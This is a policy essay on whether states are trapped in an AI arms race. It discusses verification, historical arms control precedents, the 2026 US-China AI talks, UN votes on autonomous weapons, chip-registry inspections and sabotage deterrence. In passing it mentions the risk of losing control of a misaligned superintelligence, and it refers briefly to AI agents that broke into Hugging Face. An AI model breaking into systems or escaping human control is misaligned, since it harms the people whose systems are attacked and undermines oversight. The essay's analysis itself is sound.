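Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview published on 3 October 2026 that "the risk of not being first is high". According to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*, he added that coming second would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. On CNBC a few days earlier, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports his argument that backing away while other countries carried on would be a poor strategy for the United States.

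Hardly anyone disputes that last point, which is about holding back alone. That gives a state its worst outcome in both versions of the game. People disagree about what a state should do if its rival would stop too, and Clayton doesn't address that in his reported remarks. He may not feel trapped. If a government would rather run a race it expects to win than join a mutual halt, it faces no dilemma, and better inspections won't change its mind. Clayton also denies that the country has to choose between speed and safety, comparing AI with aviation, where he says the government promoted both.

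After his group's first meeting, he added Russia, Iran and North Korea to the list of competitors. They also had significant technical abilities in AI, he said, and "we need to stay ahead of them", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The more countries a government fears, the harder it is to back out, because a deal with China alone would leave the others free to continue. But none of those three is known to be close to the frontier.

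Other American officials talk in similar terms. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race the United States must not lose, according to a Politico report relayed by the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks said in June that the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. Sacks was arguing against strict regulation at the time, so he had a reason to make the lead sound fragile.

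At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while adversaries went ahead. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* also reports him saying that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on using it responsibly. The Netherlands signed the summit's non-binding declaration. That would be pointless in a strict prisoner's dilemma, so he presumably thought rivals' choices could still change.

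### Can anyone check that a rival has stopped?

Software is hard to inspect. An inspector can count missiles, but a model's weights are a file that someone can copy in secret. A software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own targets, and the drone will look the same from outside. The evidence for this difficulty is strong for finished models and weapons but weaker for training, because frontier models still need enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to train such models on widely available hardware. No rival states have tried to verify a limit on frontier AI, so nobody knows how well verification would work.

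In a 2020 article, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating often exposes secrets that help the other side attack. Inspectors who examined an AI data centre closely might learn how to steal its models or disable it.

Civilian models are also easy to convert to military use, and the military uses of Claude and DeepSeek make this the best documented of the obstacles. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has distinctive facilities, but civilian and military AI often work the same way, so inspectors would have to examine commercial as well as military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable,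 for instance with separate hardware or verifiable watermarks.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful that states could ban superintelligence and keep ordinary AI, because they think a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and wouldn't be part of the wider economy. Their description would fit a secret government laboratory, but not the United States in 2026, where the companies closest to building superintelligence sell earlier models to millions of customers.

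### Fear of coming second, and promises that don't last

There is plenty of evidence that officials fear a decisive first-mover advantage, but little that one exists. James Fearon argues in the same RAND collection that even a country with far better AI couldn't safely attack a nuclear power. The attacker couldn't rehearse destroying every enemy weapon, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep key systems off networks. Spying might also keep any lead short. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it still couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

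Fear alone may be enough to keep a race going. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. A government that wrongly expects its rival's AI to disarm it may still race, or even attack.

Another obstacle is that leaders can't bind their successors to their promises, and there is good evidence for this. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Treaties are harder to abandon, but the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences in 2002. In a 1995 article on the causes of war, Fearon called this a commitment problem, in which a state can sincerely promise restraint today and still have every reason to break its word once it becomes stronger.

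With AI, the temptation to break an agreement could grow quickly. Aschenbrenner thinks any agreement reached around the arrival of superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a state could secretly race ahead and win before anyone responded. This depends on how fast AI can improve. Other states would probably notice if a state that cheated needed two years and a new data centre to gain a decisive advantage, but they might not if it needed only a few weeks and better software, which would make even a trustworthy government's promise worth less.

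### Contractors, budgets and careers

A state can also find it hard to stop because people inside it benefit from continuing. Weapons programmes provide contracts, jobs and promotions, and their opponents seldom have as much at stake. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, but research and flight tests continued, and President Reagan revived it in 1981.

The evidence for this sort of momentum is strong for weapons in general but mixed for AI. The Pentagon has asked for tens of billions of dollars for drones and autonomy, and it judges its AI projects by how quickly they deploy. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying over China to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. But commercial interests can also weaken the momentum. The US government has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips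 to China under certain conditions, which suggests that winning is not its only concern.

The Manhattan Project shows how work can outlast its original purpose. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944, an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, at the end of the year, and is usually described as the only scientist to resign on moral grounds. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place ten weeks later. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later testified that its staff never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after the surrender.

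When Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed, the most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Cost was also a concern for senior officials. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilisation office, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no guarantee of a weapon, and that failure would bring fierce criticism.

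This is an imperfect test because the United States was still fighting Japan, which gave leaders a military reason to finish the bomb. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had discussed using it there. Still, the danger that had justified the hurry was gone, and few people involved seem to have treated this as a reason to reconsider.

### How the missile gap misled the United States

A government can also feel trapped by a rival's lead that doesn't exist. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s, but in 1961 it had four. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

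Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, but the United States kept building and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that with better information about Soviet plans the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal. By then the Soviet Union was rapidly expanding its own.

The same kind of mistake would be harder to correct with AI, because a satellite can photograph a launch site but can't show how capable an unreleased model is or what a Chinese laboratory intends to build. Public tests of released models help, though they reveal little about secret military projects. One error doesn't show that today's estimates of China are wrong, but it does show that officials can sincerely fear a rival and speak confidently about it in public while being badly mistaken.

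### Does a rival's weapon change public opinion?

Leaders may find it easier to keep building autonomous weapons if voters support it. Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments with Americans, which gave randomly chosen groups different information and compared their answers. People were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or non-state groups were developing them, and much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

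A 2018 survey by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found a similar pattern, though it wasn't a randomised experiment. About 30% of American internet users thought the United States should develop AI for warfare, and 45% thought it should if adversaries were already doing so.

This is fairly good evidence that news of a rival's weapons raises support, at least in the short term, but it doesn't show that voters force governments to race. The questions were hypothetical, most people know little about these weapons, and the surveys are several years old. In the 2026 AP-NORC poll, far more Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control than thought competing with China was very important. A president who wanted a verified halt could probably find public support for that too.

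### Is a state that feels trapped really trapped?

The main counterargument is that a misaligned superintelligence would harm everyone, including the country that made it. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. If the loser's AI could also cause the catastrophe, the case for restraint may be even stronger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that holding back can then be best whatever the rival does, because joining the race adds a second chance of disaster.

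I think this argument is right about superintelligence if the risk is as high as many AI developers say. But leaders in both countries have to believe the risk is that high, and each side has to know that the other believes it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way. If Chinese leaders feared losing control and American leaders didn't, China might be ready to stop, but the United States would still see a prize worth racing for. Hegseth has written that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

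Even leaders who take the danger seriously may accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. The three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the first game, such officials would value building alone at close to 5, whatever the risk.

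Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for not slowing down. She thinks the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and states that fear each other tend to hide their progress.

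The counterargument is much weaker for the military AI that armies already use. A drone that finds its target despite jamming doesn't threaten to take over the country that built it, and an army without such drones may lose battles. A state may do better if it alone builds such weapons than if both sides hold back. States could therefore be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma over drones while still having good reason to agree on limits for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman's position is consistent with this, because they think a country can keep a general lead in technology without racing to build superintelligence.

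## When have states backed out of an arms race, and what is being tried for AI?

States have sometimes given up a weapon while a rival still had it. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. A country can therefore leave an arms race on its own, but others may not follow.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

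The US Army had worked on biological weapons since 1943. By the late 1960s it had a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and weapons based on anthrax, tularaemia and other diseases. The Army abandoned these weapons even though tests in the Pacific had suggested that they could infect animals across a very large area.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and by 1973 the Army had destroyed its stocks.

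Nixon's government had several reasons:

- Biological weapons added little to nuclear ones. They take days to work, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side.
- They are cheap. If the United States showed that they worked, poorer countries could copy them and threaten a superpower for a fraction of the cost of a nuclear bomb. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson made this argument to the government.
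- Giving them up was popular. In 1968 nerve gas from an Army test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had brought criticism from abroad.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making biological weapons, but Nixon overruled them. The United States lost little security by giving up biological weapons unilaterally, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

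### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspected the Soviet Union of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and broke it almost at once. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. It worked on smallpox, plague and anthrax. Some of Alibek's claims are hard to check, but an earlier defector had also described the programme,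 and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Alibek said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating as well. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited the old American sites and found no weapons work. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret programme. If he was right, the United States had given up these weapons but gave its rival a reason to keep making them. Inspections could have helped correct the Soviet belief.

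On 2 April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away hospital records. Meselson at first found the official explanation plausible. In 1992 he took a team to the city, and they mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores had escaped.

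The Soviet Union gained no obvious military advantage over the United States from years of cheating on the ban. But the ban didn't stop it from building the weapons or protect people living nearby. Outside experts needed 13 years to establish what had happened in one city.

### The missile treaty that had inspectors

Inspection worked much better for intermediate-range missiles. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. The United States responded by putting new missiles there from 1983. On 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

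Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors could measure these patterns without opening the missile, and the method revealed few other secrets.

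Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that American launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles too. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and 16 days later tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

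### What made exit possible?

In both cases, governments could give up the weapon without becoming defenceless. The United States still had nuclear weapons when it destroyed its biological weapons, and in 1987 both superpowers kept long-range missiles that could hit the same targets. Both cases also needed a leader who would accept uneven terms. Nixon got nothing in return, and Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Reagan did.

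The United States didn't need verification to stop making biological weapons, but without it there was little to make the Soviet Union stop too. Verification was also easier to arrange between two countries than among many, and the missile treaty became harder to defend once a third country mattered.

Only some uses of AI meet these conditions. An army may have no substitute for autonomous drones, but a state gives up very little by keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, since people can already make that decision. Superintelligence could resemble biological weapons, but only for governments that feared losing control of it.

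### Talks between the United States and China

The first agreement between the United States and China on military AI covered the issue on which they had the least to give up. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't define human control or agree on how to verify it.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Axios described it as a channel for AI incidents alongside a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could be useful in a crisis. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company instead, American officials could have used such a channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

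The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, which he called "SI", and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond nuclear weapons, but its meaning depends on what counts as "major". The Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon.

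China described the meeting in more general terms. Xi said the two countries should work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than the Chinese statement by reporting an agreement on minimum guardrails, but neither government is known to have published a text setting out such guardrails.

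Trump also used the visit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his government had restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and Beijing had objected. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### The February summit and the votes at the UN

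Talks among larger groups of countries have produced longer texts, but with less support from the strongest armed forces. At the summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The United States and China declined to sign, although the United States and about 60 other countries had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

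Support is much wider at the UN, where the General Assembly has voted several times on military AI. Its resolutions aren't binding.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
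| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 |

Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) gives the vote count for the 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports the rise in support a year later. The most important change since then is that the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions, voted against the third, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. China abstained.

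The nuclear resolution demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, although each has said in some form that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They apparently preferred to make this commitment voluntarily rather than have other countries demand it.

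### The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have joined. On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed another resolution on these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 163 states in favour. The Red Cross read the resolution as a call to negotiate an international agreement. Three weeks after the vote, the convention's members met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating one.

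Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. According to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

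The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

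Critics saw it as another delay. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark complained in Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that states had settled for a 14th year of talks. The mandate is still a small step forward, because it calls for the experts to write an instrument. The Red Cross has suggested that the instrument ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and limit the rest.

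Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto. A group of countries agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and by 2025 several members were planning to leave. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way might restrain the countries that signed it but would have little direct effect on the armed forces that cause the most concern.

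### Could inspectors count chips?

A limit on frontier AI training might be easier to check than a limit on weapons, because the training needs so many advanced chips. Belfield notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the chip supply chain, while between six and 59 manufacturers make each type of equipment on the nuclear export control list.

He proposes a system that governments could build in stages:

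1. Manufacturers would give every advanced chip a unique number and record it in a registry.
2. Sellers would report who received each chip, and auditors would check at random that chips were where the records said.
3. Large data centres would report how they used their chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that was busy with a secret training run might not answer in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.
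4. Inspectors would visit data centres to look for tampering.

An international agency would check each country's rules, and countries that didn't meet its standards couldn't import the best chips.

Random checks can detect cheating even when an auditor tests only a small share of the chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them. An auditor who tests 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), if the test always recognises a chip in secret use. But the auditor can test only chips in the registry, so the system would miss a country that built its own chips in secret.

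Belfield accepts that the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. His main incentive, offering chips in return for inspections, also works poorly on China at present. A country will accept that trade only if it expects to receive the chips, and the United States is tightening its restrictions. If China learns to make equally good chips, it will have even less reason to accept.

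Fujimoto and Benz raise the more basic objection that missile inspectors could measure neutrons, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous. Researchers are studying how these models work internally, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts generally accept. AI may also change a great deal during negotiations. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for full arms control, and that countries could begin by being more open about their military AI research.

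This is a serious problem for a treaty on military uses, because inspectors would need to know what a model does. It matters less for a limit on new training, which inspectors could enforce by counting chips and checking how data centres use them, without understanding the model.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose restraining rivals without a treaty, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because every state would expect this, none would try.

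A state could begin the sabotage by spying and covertly interfering with training runs. If that failed, it might openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states already have many of these abilities, so this kind of deterrence is close to the current situation. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance what would provoke an attack, and large data centres to be built away from cities.

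MAIM has an advantage over an unverified ban because it doesn't depend on trusting a rival's promise. It also gives states a reason to accept inspections, which could show that they aren't doing anything worth attacking. But nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its project. If a state has a 70% chance of noticing a project in time and a 70% chance of then stopping it, the project still has a 51% chance of escaping sabotage, and some governments would accept those odds.

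Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, partly because governments may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence. Ordinary commercial training runs look much like a bid for dominance, and there is no agreed line between the two. A state could also respond to the threat by hiding or burying its data centres, which would make inspections harder.

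The most worrying possibility is an attack by mistake. Soviet scientists believed that the United States still had a biological weapons programme when it no longer did. Under MAIM, a similar error about AI could lead one nuclear power to bomb another.

### Would state control make an agreement easier?

State control has one clear advantage in arms control. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an order because it belonged to the Army. If the government ran the only American frontier project, a president could stop it the same way, and China would have only one organisation to watch.

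But a government can bind an industry without owning it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, and members must pass laws that make their companies comply. The United States would need similar powers over AI developers before it could promise China that it would limit training. The voluntary review and the White House accord don't provide those powers.

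Private ownership can make it harder for states to agree on inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared they would expose biotechnology companies' trade secrets. AI developers would probably raise the same objection, since they have already limited what outside evaluators can see.

Secrecy is a greater problem with a state project, particularly a military one. A defence ministry has more to hide from foreign inspectors than a company does, and it can call almost anything a matter of national security. Because the Soviet Union had a single authority, it could easily promise in 1972 to give up biological weapons and then break that promise. Biopreparat's civilian work helped hide its weapons work, and a government could plausibly hide a military AI project inside an ordinary commercial data centre in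 a similar way.

Private control makes it easier for staff to warn the public. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Such a letter can't commit their employers, let alone a government, but foreign governments can see from it that some of the people building the technology want to slow down. Employees of a classified project could be prosecuted for revealing what worried them. Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect to Britain in 1989 to give the West its first detailed account of Biopreparat.
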